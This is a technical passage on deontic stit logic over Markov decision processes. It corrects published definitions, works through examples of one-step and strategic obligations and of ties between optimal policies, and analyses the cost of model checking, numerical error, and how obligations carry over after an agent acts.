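The five-history tree from the 2022 paper illustrates both kinds of obligation. At m the agent chooses between K₁ and K₂. If it takes K₁, it reaches m′ and chooses between K₃ and K₄.

| History | Actions | Probability, given the actions | Value | Statements true on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | K₁, K₃ | 1 | 7 | A |
| h2 | K₁, K₄ | 0.7 | 8 | B, H |
| h3 | K₁, K₄ | 0.3 | 4 | B, T |
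| h4 | K₂ | 0.5 | 10 | B, H |
| h5 | K₂ | 0.5 | 5 | B, T |

With Q(K₂) = 7.5, Q(K₃) = 7 and Q(K₄) = 6.8, K₂ is the only best action at m. It guarantees B, so the agent ought to ensure B in both senses.

In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas raised the value of h1 from 7 to 10, which makes K₁ the only best action at m. K₁ allows h1, but it also allows h2 and h3, on which A is false, so the agent has no one-step obligation to ensure A. But the optimal strategy is K₁ followed by K₃, which allows only h1, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A.

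A value of 7.5 for h1 lies exactly on the border, where K₁ and K₂ tie:

| Value of h1 | Best actions at m | Histories that an optimal strategy can produce | One-step obligation | Strategic obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | K₂ | h4, h5 | B | B |
| 7.5 | K₁ and K₂ | h1, h4, h5 | neither A nor B | neither A nor B |
| 10 | K₁ | h1 | neither A nor B | A |

The formal definition behind these verdicts needs a small correction. As printed in 2024, it requires a history to belong to the strategy's chosen action at every moment after m, even at moments the history does not pass through. Histories h4 and h5 never reach m′, so they would fail the requirement there, and a strategy that begins with K₂ would allow no history at all. Such a strategy would vacuously guarantee everything, even a contradiction. The requirement should apply only to moments on the history itself, which is clearly the intended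 meaning.

The paper also considers a strategy that permits both K₁ and K₂ at m but only K₃ at m′. K₃ rules out h2 and h3, so the strategy allows only h1, h4 and h5, not all five histories as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state. Their conclusion that the strategy guarantees neither A nor B is still correct.

### Probability bounds need a policy

The statements A and B are true on some histories and false on others. A PCTL formula such as P≥0.95 [◇clear] is instead true or false at a moment, because a probability describes all the ways things may go from that moment on.

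This causes a problem for the definition of obligation, which requires each best action to be a subset of |φ|ₘ, the set of histories through m on which φ holds. If φ is true at m, |φ|ₘ contains every history through m and every action guarantees φ, while if φ is false at m, |φ|ₘ is empty and no action does. Whether φ is obligatory therefore doesn't depend on which actions are best. At the root of the lorry tree, P≥0.95 [◇clear] is false because the car might stay where it is. Taken literally, the definition gives the car no obligation to ensure this bound, but the 2022 algorithm reports one.

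The algorithm gives the sensible answer because it tests φ separately in each restricted model. The definition needs the same relativization:

- For a one-step obligation, P≥ρ [ψ] holds relative to an action K if ψ has a probability of at least ρ under every policy that begins with K.
- For a strategic obligation, P≥ρ [ψ] holds relative to a policy π if ψ has a probability of at least ρ in the Markov chain that π produces.

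Makarova and Abbas use the strategic version, but they do not present it as a correction. They write that a state satisfies φ *under π*, and call a policy π feasible if the initial state satisfies φ under π.

The caption to the five-history tree in the 2022 paper suggests another reading, on which P≥0.5 [H] holds at m/h4 because H is true on h4 and h4 has a probability of at least 0.5. This confuses the probability of a history with the probability of an event, which is the total probability of all histories on which the event occurs. Under K₂, B is certain, but h4 and h5 each have a probability of 0.5, so this reading would make P≥0.9 [B] false. Under K₁, the probability of H depends on the agent's later choice, and is 0 if the agent takes K₃ and 0.7 if it takes K₄. K₁ therefore guarantees P≤0.7 [H] but no lower bound above zero.

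The two relativized readings also differ when one probability bound is nested inside another. For instance, a designer may want the car to remain, with probability at least 0.9, in states from which it reaches the exit with probability at least 0.8. In the strategic reading, the inner probability is the car's chance of reaching the exit if it keeps following π. In the one-step reading, the inner bound must hold under every policy available at the later moment, so it fails if the car has even one option to drive past the exit.

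### Randomized policies

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) define a strategy as a function that assigns a set of actions to each moment. This definition does not cover the stochastic policies used in reinforcement learning, which assign a probability to each action.

Researchers on controller synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers that meet a specification, call a set-valued policy a multi-strategy (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015, *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*). A multi-strategy allows several actions in a state and leaves the choice among them to the person or program running the system. It is sound if the required property holds whichever allowed actions are chosen. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should reach its destination in at most five moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so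 a multi-strategy that allows both is sound.

A set of actions therefore requires a worst-case check, which can be too strict for an agent that randomizes. Suppose a car crosses a junction either slowly, without risk, or fast, with a crash probability of 0.05. If it goes fast one time in ten, its overall crash probability is 0.005, which satisfies P≤0.01 [◇crash]. The corresponding set, {slow, fast}, fails the same test because its worst case is 0.05.

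The gap is larger for the car that tosses a coin before overtaking. Its set of actions, {stay, overtake}, allows it to stay behind the lorry forever, so the lowest probability of reaching the clear lane is 0. The actual probability is 0.97, because a fair coin almost surely comes up heads eventually.

For a plain bound the error is always on the side of caution, since a policy that chooses only among the allowed actions cannot do worse than their worst case. But a designer who wants to know whether a particular stochastic policy makes a bound true should compute the chain that it produces. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, give the standard formula:

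P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a available in s.

In the resulting chain, at each step behind the lorry, the coin-tossing car stays there with probability 0.5, reaches the clear lane with probability 0.485 and crashes with probability 0.015. The probability x of ever reaching the clear lane satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.485, so x = 0.97. If the agent's choices also depend on the past, the states of the chain are whole finite histories, as in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025). The chain is then a tree like the unfolded MDP, but with the agent's choices averaged out.

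Makarova and Abbas exclude stochastic policies because a deterministic optimal policy often exists. This is a good reason when determining which obligations an MDP has, since those depend on optimal behaviour, but not when checking whether a given agent meets them, because many trained agents randomize. The method that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose for repairing a policy adjusts the probabilities of its actions, so it generally produces a stochastic policy. The deletion step in their strategic check cannot represent such a policy, because it would keep every action with a positive probability but discard the probabilities, leaving Storm with an MDP instead of a Markov chain.

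### Ties between optimal policies

The definition of a strategic obligation refers to all optimal strategies, but the 2024 algorithm checks only one. It assumes that the optimal policy is unique and uses a tie-breaking rule to pick one if it is not.

In the five-history tree, K₁ and K₂ tie when h1 is worth 7.5. A checker that breaks the tie by picking K₁ reports that the agent ought to ensure A, while one that picks K₂ reports that the agent ought to ensure B. No history in the tree satisfies both A and B, so two engineers with different tie-breaking rules could get incompatible duties for the same agent, even though an agent's duties never conflict in this logic. By the definition, the agent has neither duty and ought to ensure only that A or B holds.

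A tie between policies does not always affect whether an obligation is satisfied. Makarova and Abbas describe a robot on a small grid with two equally good policies among those that satisfy a constraint. The policies differ in whether the robot goes west or north from one state, but both reach the target with probability 0.5, so a checker gets the same result with either.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention that the algorithm could test all optimal policies instead. Testing them one at a time would be slow, since twenty states with two tied actions each already give more than a million deterministic policies. For discounted rewards there is a shorter way:

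1. Compute the value of every action in every state.
2. Delete only the actions that are worse than the best one in their state, and keep all ties.
3. Ask the model checker for the worst-case probability in the remaining MDP, which is the lowest for a lower bound and the highest for an upper bound.

This works because in a finite MDP with discounted rewards, a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it takes a best action in every state. Both *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) and *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) state this fact, and the latter recalls the proof. If a policy takes only best actions, the optimal values satisfy that policy's own Bellman equation. The equation has only one solution, so the policy earns the optimal values. Conversely, a policy that earns the optimal values in every state must be taking a best action in each. (A policy that errs only in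 states it never reaches is also optimal from the starting state, but its errors do not affect any probability computed from there.)

The policies that remain after step 2 are therefore exactly the optimal ones, including those that alternate or randomize between tied actions. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of test for plans that leave several actions open. If the worst choices among the allowed actions meet the threshold, all other choices do too. Under the set-valued definition of a strategy, the set of all tied best actions is the largest optimal strategy, and step 3 checks that strategy.

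In the tied five-history tree, step 2 keeps K₁ and K₂ at m and K₃ at m′. The lowest probability is 0 for both A (under K₂) and B (under K₁), so the check correctly reports neither obligation. The highest probability of H is 0.5, so the agent ought to ensure P≤0.5 [H]. A checker that broke the tie in favour of K₁ would wrongly report a stricter duty to rule out H.

This method depends on discounting. Suppose that the car behind the lorry were rewarded only for eventually reaching the clear lane, no matter when. Staying for one more step would not reduce its expected reward, since it could still overtake later and succeed with probability 0.97. Both actions would tie, so the pruned MDP would include the policy of staying forever, which never succeeds. Savas and colleagues prune an MDP this way to maximize the probability of reaching a target, and note that taking only the remaining actions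 is necessary but not sufficient for that goal. With discounted rewards, waiting lowers the expected value (17.61 against 18.46 in the original example), so the tie does not arise.

Value iteration produces approximate values, so a program that tests for exact equality may miss a tie between optimal actions. If each action's value is accurate to within δ, the program should keep every action whose computed value is within 2δ of the highest. It may then keep a few slightly suboptimal actions and miss an obligation, but it will not report a false obligation for a plain bound.

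An obligation's content can also negate or combine probability bounds. Under a fixed policy, ¬P≤0.6 [ψ] means the same as P>0.6 [ψ], so the engineer should rewrite negated bounds this way before running the worst-case check. A disjunction is harder to check because one of its bounds may hold under some optimal policies and the other under the rest. Each bound then fails in the worst case, even though every optimal policy satisfies the disjunction. The 2024 paper includes an implication between two bounds, which is equivalent to a disjunction. When several policies tie for optimal, checking it would require a query that considers both probabilities together.

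### What the deontic operator adds

When the optimal policy is unique, the strategic check consists of computing that policy and testing a PCTL formula on the resulting chain, which requires no knowledge of deontic logic.

*Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) argues that PCTL is inadequate because it cannot distinguish what should be the case from what is. Its main example is a duty that arises only when the agent has violated another. A formula for such a duty must express both what the agent ought to do and what it has done, but an ordinary PCTL formula, tested on a single chain, describes only one.

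The argument holds for single formulas, but an engineer can run two checks. Testing φ on the chain of the optimal policy shows whether the MDP has the obligation, and testing φ on the chain of the actual policy shows whether the agent makes the obligation's content true. She can also check properties that EAU cannot express, such as "with probability at least 0.99, the car never enters a state where it has this obligation and violates it". EAU's grammar, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define it, does not allow an obligation inside a probability bound. But she can compute, for each state, whether the obligation holds there and whether the actual policy violates it, label the states accordingly, and write the property in ordinary PCTL.

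A stronger reason for the operator is that it quantifies over a different set of policies. The standard queries in a model checker ask whether a bound holds under *every* policy or under *some* policy. The deontic operator asks whether it holds under every *optimal* policy. In the lorry example, the results are:

| Content | Every policy | Some policy | Every optimal policy, *crashed* worth 0 per step | Every optimal policy, *crashed* worth −100 per step |
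|---|---|---|---|---|
| P≥0.95 [◇clear] | false | true | true | false |
| P≤0.01 [◇crashed] | false | true | false | true |

The designer's choice of rewards affects the answer to the deontic query but not the answers to the two standard queries.

The operator loses much of its deontic character when no policies tie for optimal. A unique optimal policy induces a single Markov chain, which satisfies either φ or ¬φ for every PCTL formula φ, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure whichever one holds. With the original rewards, the car behind the lorry has no obligation to keep its crash probability at or below 0.01, so it has an obligation to keep it *above* 0.01. A permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so everything permitted is also obligatory. Only ties leave anything optional, and the 2024 checker removes them. A designer who reads the checker's output as a list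 of what the agent is required to do, rather than what it happens to do when it acts optimally, will find requirements that nobody intended.

Makarova and Abbas appear to be the only researchers who published further work on stit logic over MDPs in 2025 or 2026. Other recent work leaves out either stit logic or MDPs. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds time to deontic stit logic but uses a different kind of model. *From Actions to Obligations* derives obligations from expected moral value, in models that describe how actions change what agents know. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning agents on MDPs but handles norms with formal argumentation.

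The role of an obligation has also changed since 2022. In the 2022 paper, an obligation is something an engineer discovers about an agent's rewards. The 2024 paper adds a case in which the design team starts from a required obligation and modifies the optimal policy to satisfy the obligation's content. Makarova and Abbas likewise treat an obligation as a constraint that the designer imposes, and they acknowledge that their main theorem does not use the stit machinery. To keep the link between obligation and utility, they suppose that the constraint reflects a second, implicit reward, and that satisfying the constraint means acting optimally for this reward. They suspect that for some PCTL formulas no suitable reward exists.

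In some MDPs, no discounted reward makes the optimal policies exactly those that satisfy a given probabilistic constraint. Suppose that a car passes two junctions and can cross each one slowly, without risk, or fast, with a crash probability of 0.05. The constraint P≤0.06 [◇crash] allows the car to cross fast at either junction but not at both, since that would raise the crash probability to 0.0975. If some discounted reward made exactly the permitted policies optimal, crossing fast would be a best action at each junction. A policy that crosses fast at both would then take a best action everywhere, so it would also be optimal. But that policy breaks the constraint, so no such reward exists for this MDP.

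The difficulty comes from equating meeting an obligation with being optimal. In a wider sense, an agent meets an obligation if its behaviour makes the content of the obligation true. If crashing carries a heavy penalty, crossing slowly at both junctions is optimal, and the MDP has the obligation to ensure P≤0.06 [◇crash]. A car that crosses fast at one junction meets this obligation in the wider sense, but it is not optimal.

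## How the checks scale

In either logic, checking an obligation means ranking the actions and then testing the obligation's content on whatever the best actions allow. Both steps are quick for a controller as small as Girault's. The running time grows at a rate that depends on whether the designer adds states, writes a longer formula or attaches a condition.

### The bound for DAU

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved in 2021 that their check of an unconditional obligation takes a number of steps at most proportional to

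2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|).

Here |T| is the number of states and transitions in the stit automaton, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any one state, c is the cost of finding an action's best and worst values, and |φ| is the length of the CTL* formula. No state has more than σ available actions, since each action has at least one transition of its own.

The bound is exponential only in the length of the formula, because a model checker tracks which of the formula's parts currently hold, and n parts can hold in up to 2^n combinations. With |T| = 100, σ = 4 and a formula of length 5, the bound is 26,400 + 8c. Doubling the size of the automaton roughly doubles the bound, but doubling the length of the formula raises it to 820,000 + 8c.

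Deadlines make formulas long. "The car reaches the exit lane within 20 steps" takes 20 nested "next" operators, which contribute a factor of at least 2^20 to the bound. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention an encoding that takes less computation by adding a counter to the model. The counter multiplies the number of states by at most 21.

The term c can represent a lot of computation. When a run's value is its lowest weight, the 2021 method goes through every loop that contains no smaller loop. An automaton with ten states, each connected to all the others, has 1,112,073 such loops. A faster method exists. If every state has an outgoing transition, the worst run's value is the smallest weight that the agent can reach. The best run's value is the highest weight for which an infinite run remains after all transitions with lower weights are deleted. The program finds it by trying increasing weights,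 which takes at most one search of the graph for each distinct weight.

### Conditions with a horizon

For an obligation that applies only given B, where B settles within τ steps, the bound becomes

σ(|T| + σ^τ · |T|² · 2^|B| + σ^τ · c) + σ · |T| · 2^|φ|.

The new factor σ^τ comes from listing the openings of τ steps that satisfy B. With four transitions out of each state and a horizon of ten steps, there can be 4^10 = 1,048,576 openings. If |T| = 100 and B has length 3, the largest term is about 3.4 × 10^11. A program that performed a billion operations per second would take up to five and a half minutes, or up to four days with a horizon of 15 steps.

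This gets much worse with several cars, because their transitions multiply. Three cars with four transitions each have up to 64 joint transitions, and 64^10 is about 10^18.

The program can avoid listing the openings, however. Suppose B is "the van brakes within ten steps". The engineer can extend each state with a step counter from 0 to 10 and a record of whether the van has braked, which makes 22 copies of the original automaton. The program then compares only runs on which the van has braked by step 10. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially, although a complicated condition would need a longer record.

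Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report no running times for the highway controller, so it is unclear how close a typical DAU check comes to these bounds.

### Value iteration and probability formulas

The 2022 paper by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gives no bound on the running time for EAU, but the check consists of standard parts whose running times are well known. Each sweep of value iteration goes through all the transitions and multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ. Reducing the error to a millionth of its initial value takes up to 132 sweeps if γ = 0.9 and 1,375 if γ = 0.99. For an MDP with 3 million transitions, 1,375 sweeps make about 4 billion small updates.

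The probabilistic model checker then tests the content, once for each tied best action in the one-step check and once in the strategic check. For PCTL, the time is polynomial in the size of the model and linear in the length of the formula, because the checker works from the inside out. To test whether a car probably stays in states from which it can probably reach the exit, the checker first labels the states that satisfy the inner bound, then tests the outer bound as a simple property of those labels. A deadline of n steps requires n sweeps.

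This advantage holds only if each P operator contains a single temporal operator, such as "until". Requirements like "with probability at least 0.9, the car gives way again and again and never blocks the junction for good" combine several, so they need full linear-time formulas inside P. The 2022 semantics allows such formulas, although the paper calls the language PCTL.

Linear-time formulas take much more computation to check on an MDP. The agent has to choose before the random outcomes are known, so the checker must track the formula with a deterministic automaton, whose state depends only on what has happened so far. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. To illustrate the growth roughly, 2^(2^3) is 256 and 2^(2^5) is more than 4 billion. The formulas engineers write usually produce far smaller automata. On a Markov chain, where no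 choices remain, a single exponential is enough. The strategic check tests these formulas on a chain, which gives it an advantage over the one-step check.

### The cartpole experiment

In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas timed their strategic checks on cartpole, a standard control task in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The system's state has four continuous variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation), but a model checker needs a finite model. They therefore compiled one from recorded runs, using the DAC-MDP ("Deep Averagers with Costs") construction.

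Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, introduced this construction for learning from a fixed set of data. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. To estimate what action a does in state s, the program finds the k records of action a whose states are closest to s. Then:

- the probability of moving to s′ is the share of these k records that end in s′
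- the reward is the average of the k recorded rewards, minus a constant C times the average distance from s to the recorded states.

Every transition leads to a state that appears in the data, so the model is finite even though the real system has infinitely many states.

The compiled cartpole model had 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and over 3 million transitions, or about four possible next states for each action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked 20 formulas on a machine with 16 GiB of memory and an old laptop processor.

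| | Strategic obligation | Strategic ability |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the optimal policy ensure the content? | Does any policy ensure the content? |
| Actions left in each state | 1 | 15 |
| Transitions to check | roughly 200,000 | over 3 million |
| Time | about 21 to 25 seconds | about 47 to 63 seconds |

Checking an obligation is faster than checking an ability because value iteration first uses the rewards to find an optimal policy, which fixes every choice. The checker then solves equations for a Markov chain about one fifteenth the size of the MDP. To check an ability, it has to keep all 15 actions, since any of them might belong to a policy that ensures the content. The times differ by a factor of only two or three, so much of each is presumably spent on work that does not depend on the number of remaining actions. An engineer with many formulas can run value iteration just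 once, because the optimal policy does not depend on the formula.

The gap can be much wider if the content combines several probability bounds. In the original lorry example, one policy reaches the clear lane with probability at least 0.95 and another keeps the crash probability at or below 0.01, but no policy does both. Two separate ability checks would succeed without showing whether a single policy can meet both bounds. Finding a single deterministic policy that satisfies a whole PCTL formula is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If the optimal policy is unique, the obligation check avoids this search because it can test each bound on the same chain.

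### What a verdict on the compiled model covers

The check determines what the compiled model's optimal policy ensures, but a neural network trained on the same task may choose other actions. To test the network, an engineer could feed it each of the 50,000 states, keep only the actions it chooses, and check the resulting chain. This would cover the network's behaviour only at recorded states, and the transition probabilities would still be estimates.

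The estimates are poor for rare events. With k = 5, the model gives any next state that appears in the records a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose an action causes a crash one time in a hundred. Five independent records of it contain no crash with probability 0.99^5, or about 0.95, and the model then estimates the crash probability as zero. Weighting the records by distance, as Shrestha and colleagues do in practice, changes the nonzero probabilities, but a next state missing from the records still gets probability zero. A verdict that the agent ought to ensure P≤0.01 [◇crash] is therefore weak evidence unless k is much larger.

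The distance penalty also affects the obligations. Suppose that swerving earns 10 and braking earns 8, but that swerving is rare in the data, with an average distance of 3. If C = 1, swerving drops to 7 and the agent ought to brake, but only because data on swerving is scarce, not because of the task itself. But when Shrestha and colleagues removed the penalty on cartpole by setting C to zero, the policies performed extremely poorly on all three of their 100,000-record datasets. A very large C worked well on records from a well-trained agent but failed on random and mixed ones, because the policy stayed close to bad examples.

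Shrestha and colleagues do prove a lower bound on how well the compiled policy performs in the real system. The bound subtracts

2(L · d + Q · ε)/(1 − γ), where ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2k)),

from the best achievable value. L measures how abruptly values can change between nearby states, d is the worst average distance to the neighbours, Q is the highest action value in the model, M is the largest number of distinct neighbour sets, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 5, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the deduction is at least twelve times Q, even with M = 1. At this k the theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful. It also concerns only total reward, so even a tight version would not bound the error in a crash probability.

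### More variables, more states

Four variables with 15 possible values each give 50,625 combinations, about as many as the cartpole model has states. Adding a second cart and pole would double the variables to eight and raise the combinations to over 2.5 billion. This growth is known as the state explosion problem.

The number of states can grow quickly even in simple systems. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* models a children's game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, while the full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has around 22,500.

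A DAC-MDP has at most as many core states as the dataset has records, so it does not grow in this way. But with more variables, the same number of records lie further apart, so the neighbours become less relevant and the distance penalties rise. This makes the model worse, although the check still finishes quickly.

### Numerical error

A small error in value iteration can change which action counts as best. In the junction example, crossing slowly is worth 8. If a crash is worth −30.0001, crossing fast is worth 7.999995. A program with an error of 0.00001 could rank crossing fast first, and the crash probability under its "optimal" policy would then be 0.05 instead of 0.

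For discounted rewards, the engineer can at least bound the error. If no value changes by more than ε in the last sweep, the remaining error is at most εγ/(1 − γ), ignoring rounding error. This bound is 9ε for γ = 0.9 and 999ε for γ = 0.999.

Probabilities of eventually reaching a state have no discount factor, so this bound does not apply to them. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) explains that ordinary value iteration stops when two successive results are close, and that for some models the result is then arbitrarily wrong. Suppose that at each step a car crashes with probability 0.0000001, leaves the road for good with the same probability, and otherwise drives on. The probability that it eventually crashes is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 0.0000001 after one sweep. A program that stops when the change is below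 0.000001 returns that value, so P≤0.01 [◇crash] wrongly passes.

Interval iteration prevents this by also computing an upper estimate and continuing until the two estimates are close. In this example the upper estimate is still almost 1 after the first sweep, so the program continues, and it would need about 69 million sweeps to converge to within a millionth. On a chain, the program can instead solve the equation for the crash probability directly.

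Value iteration can give the wrong answer when a bound equals the true probability. The car that tosses a coin before overtaking reaches the clear lane with probability exactly 0.97. Value iteration approaches this number from below, so a program that stops at 0.969999 wrongly rejects P≥0.97 [◇clear].

Most probabilistic model checkers use approximate arithmetic with a typical tolerance of 10^-6, according to *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025). This work lets a checker produce a certificate that a separate program can use to verify the answer without trusting the checker's code. The floating-point paper proves that an implementation of interval iteration is correct, including its rounding, and builds it into the model checker mcsta. Neither method makes the compiled probabilities more accurate. When a model estimates each probability from a handful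 of records, the sampling error is usually far larger than 10^-6.

### The present reach of model checkers

The main limit on model size is often memory. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) report in *UMB* that probabilistic model checkers now very often list every state, transition and probability explicitly. At 16 bytes per transition, the cartpole model from the 2024 experiment takes about 50 megabytes, less than one per cent of the machine's 16 GiB. The full 16 GiB could hold roughly a billion transitions, or about 18 million cartpole-like states, if none were needed as working space.

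Optimal policies can also be found for larger models. In 2020, Shrestha and colleagues scaled value iteration to millions of states by running it on a graphics processor, which made it 20 to 1,000 times faster. They also compiled models from Atari datasets with 2.5 million records. If the checking times grew in proportion to the number of states, a model with 2.5 million states would take about 20 minutes per obligation and 40 to 50 minutes per ability on the old laptop processor, though slow convergence could make the real times much longer. Recent work on large models still uses value iteration as the basic procedure. One example, *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025), also describes a variant that uses each new value within the same sweep and converges faster in practice.

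Reading the model can also take much of the time. A model compiled from data has no short description in a modelling language, so engineers have usually passed such models between programs as long text files. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed a compact binary format to replace these files, and the current versions of PRISM, Storm and mcsta support it. An EAU tool that finds the policy in one program and checks the formula in another would benefit from this format.

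PRISM and Storm also support interval MDPs, in which each transition probability is a range instead of a number. This suits models built from data, because the tools can then check a bound against every probability in the range. The ranges are wide when there are few records. After five independent trials without a crash, a 95 per cent confidence limit allows a crash probability of up to 0.45, and it takes 299 trials without a crash to bring the limit below 0.01. The ranges also make the value of each action uncertain, which is a problem for EAU. If the ranges of two actions' values overlap, the definition of the ought does not determine which action is best.

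## How obligations change after the agent acts

Each check so far concerns the agent's obligations at a single moment. Once the agent acts, fewer histories remain open, the available actions are ranked again, and obligations can appear or disappear. *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* notes that this matters in verifying security policies, where it may be unclear what happens to an obligation about the future that has not yet been fulfilled. In 2021 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas looked for rules in DAU of the form "if the agent has this obligation now, it has that obligation at the next moment".

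### Two plausible patterns that fail

The first pattern is that a duty to ensure φ next becomes, at the next moment, a duty to ensure φ:

⊙[α cstit: Xφ] → X⊙[α cstit: φ].

The second concerns a duty to ensure φ eventually. If the agent does not ensure this now but could still do so at the next moment, the duty should persist:

⊙[α cstit: ◇φ] ∧ ¬[α cstit: ◇φ] ∧ X∃[α cstit: ◇φ] → X⊙[α cstit: ◇φ].

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas refute each with a small tree, but a single invented tree can refute both. In it, an electric car with a low battery approaches an exit that leads to a charging station.

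| History | First choice | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | take the exit | the car is charging at the next moment | 10 |
| h2 | drive on | it turns back and charges later | 3 |
| h3 | drive on | it goes home without charging | 5 |

Taking the exit dominates driving on, so the car ought to ensure that it is charging at the next moment, and therefore that it charges eventually. If it drives on instead, it is on the road at the next moment and cannot make it true that it is already charging. Since ought implies can, it no longer has the obligation to be charging at that moment.

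The second pattern also fails, even though it covers only duties that the agent can still fulfill. The earlier lapse may seem harmless because the duty had become impossible, but here the car could still turn back and charge. Turning back is worth only 3, while going home is worth 5. Going home is now the only best action, so the car no longer has a duty to charge eventually. Because it ignored that duty, it now has a duty never to charge.

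In this tree, as in both published counterexamples, the agent begins with an action that is not among the best. The duty came from the best action, and the agent is no longer on any history that action allowed.

### Patterns that hold after a best action

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a statement a*, which is true at m/h if the action that contains h is one of the best at m. With it they obtain three valid patterns:

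1. ⊙[α cstit: Xφ] ∧ a* → X⊙[α cstit: φ]
2. ⊙[α cstit: ◇φ] ∧ a* ∧ ∀¬φ → X⊙[α cstit: ◇φ]
3. ⊙[α cstit: φ ∨ Xψ] ∧ [α cstit: ¬φ] ∧ a* → X⊙[α cstit: ψ]

All three proofs depend on the fact that every history through the next moment m′ belongs to K, the action just taken. This holds in stit trees because an agent cannot choose between histories that divide only later.

- For the first pattern, K is a best action, so Xφ holds on all its histories. Hence φ holds at m′ on every history through m′. Every action at m′ guarantees φ, and so the best ones do.
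- For the second, every history in K satisfies ◇φ, but φ is false now on all of them. It must therefore come true at m′ or later, whichever history comes about.
- For the third, every history in K satisfies φ or Xψ, and none satisfies φ, so all of them satisfy Xψ. The rest is as in the first proof.

The condition ∀¬φ is needed in the second pattern because φ might be true now and never again. (The printed proof of the first pattern goes straight from φ on the actual history to a duty to ensure φ, leaving out the fact about K. The printed proof of the third subtracts the wrong set, the histories where φ is false instead of those where it is true, which would leave K empty.)

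### Inherited duties that nobody can fail

These proofs show that in each case the content is true on *every* history through m′, which is more than the patterns state. The agent therefore cannot avoid it, and the first pattern could equally end in X∀φ, "at the next moment φ is settled". The inherited duty holds only as a duty to ensure a tautology does, regardless of how the actions at m′ are ranked. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their definitions.

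In the example that introduces the topic, someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, does not go today, and so ought to go tomorrow. The third pattern covers this example only if what the person does today already makes tomorrow's visit unavoidable. This is because the pattern's premises require that staying away today be a best action, and every best action must guarantee a visit today or tomorrow. A person who stays at home and can still decide either way tomorrow does not satisfy the premises.

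Changing the content of the duty to a deliberate act does not help, because no agent in DAU can have a one-step duty to ensure that it will deliberately do something at the next moment. If a best action guaranteed that the agent will deliberately see to it that ψ at m′, then ψ would hold on every history through m′. That would make ψ inevitable at m′, and an agent cannot deliberately see to something inevitable.

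The patterns have a modest use in monitoring. Once a program has confirmed a duty about the next moment and detects that the agent has taken one of its best actions, it can mark the duty as fulfilled without running another check.

Strategic obligations depend on what every optimal policy ensures, so the agent may still have to act to meet them after its first action. Suppose the exit leads to a fork where the car can pull into the charging bay (10) or drive past it (4). Under expected value, the car has a strategic duty to charge but no one-step duty to do so. The strategic duty persists after the car takes the exit, because an optimal policy from the fork is the remainder of an optimal policy from the start. The car can still violate this duty by driving past the bay.

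Probability bounds add another way for obligations to lapse, even when the agent acts optimally. The car behind the lorry ought to ensure P≥0.95 [◇clear], and overtaking is its best action. Overtaking leads to a crash with probability 0.03, and the car cannot reach the clear lane from *crashed*, so the obligation no longer holds there. In DAU, a best action guarantees the obligation's content on every history, whereas here it guarantees only a probability, which changes once the outcome is settled. The second valid pattern therefore does not hold in EAU for contents with probability bounds.

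### A pattern for agents that act badly

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also offer a pattern without a*:

⊙[α cstit: φ ∨ Xψ] ∧ [α cstit: ¬φ] ∧ X∃[α cstit: ψ] → X⊙[α cstit: ψ].

The ill relative's case requires this pattern. The agent owed a visit today or tomorrow, made sure not to visit today, and can still go tomorrow, so it ought to go tomorrow. The pattern is not valid in general, but it holds in models that meet this condition at every moment: whenever an action rules out φ and leads to a next moment where the agent could guarantee ψ, every best action at that next moment guarantees ψ.

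The condition is that anyone who has not visited today and can visit tomorrow ought to visit tomorrow. The pattern's conclusion therefore follows from its second and third premises alone, without the original duty. In such a model, a person who never owed a visit and stayed at home for good reason acquires the same duty to visit tomorrow as someone who broke a duty today.

A designer can still use the condition as a guide when choosing values. Suppose that visiting today is worth 10, visiting only tomorrow 6 and never visiting 7. If the agent misses today's visit, staying away is best and the duty to visit lapses. If the designer raises the value of visiting only tomorrow from 6 to 8, the duty survives. The lemma describes the property that the values must have, but it gives no reason to expect a given set of values to have it.

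### Duties that arise from a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that takes effect when an agent has broken another one. In their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give it the following general form, with X here in place of their sign for "next":

⊗[α s-stit: A] ∧ ¬A → ⊗[α s-stit: XB].

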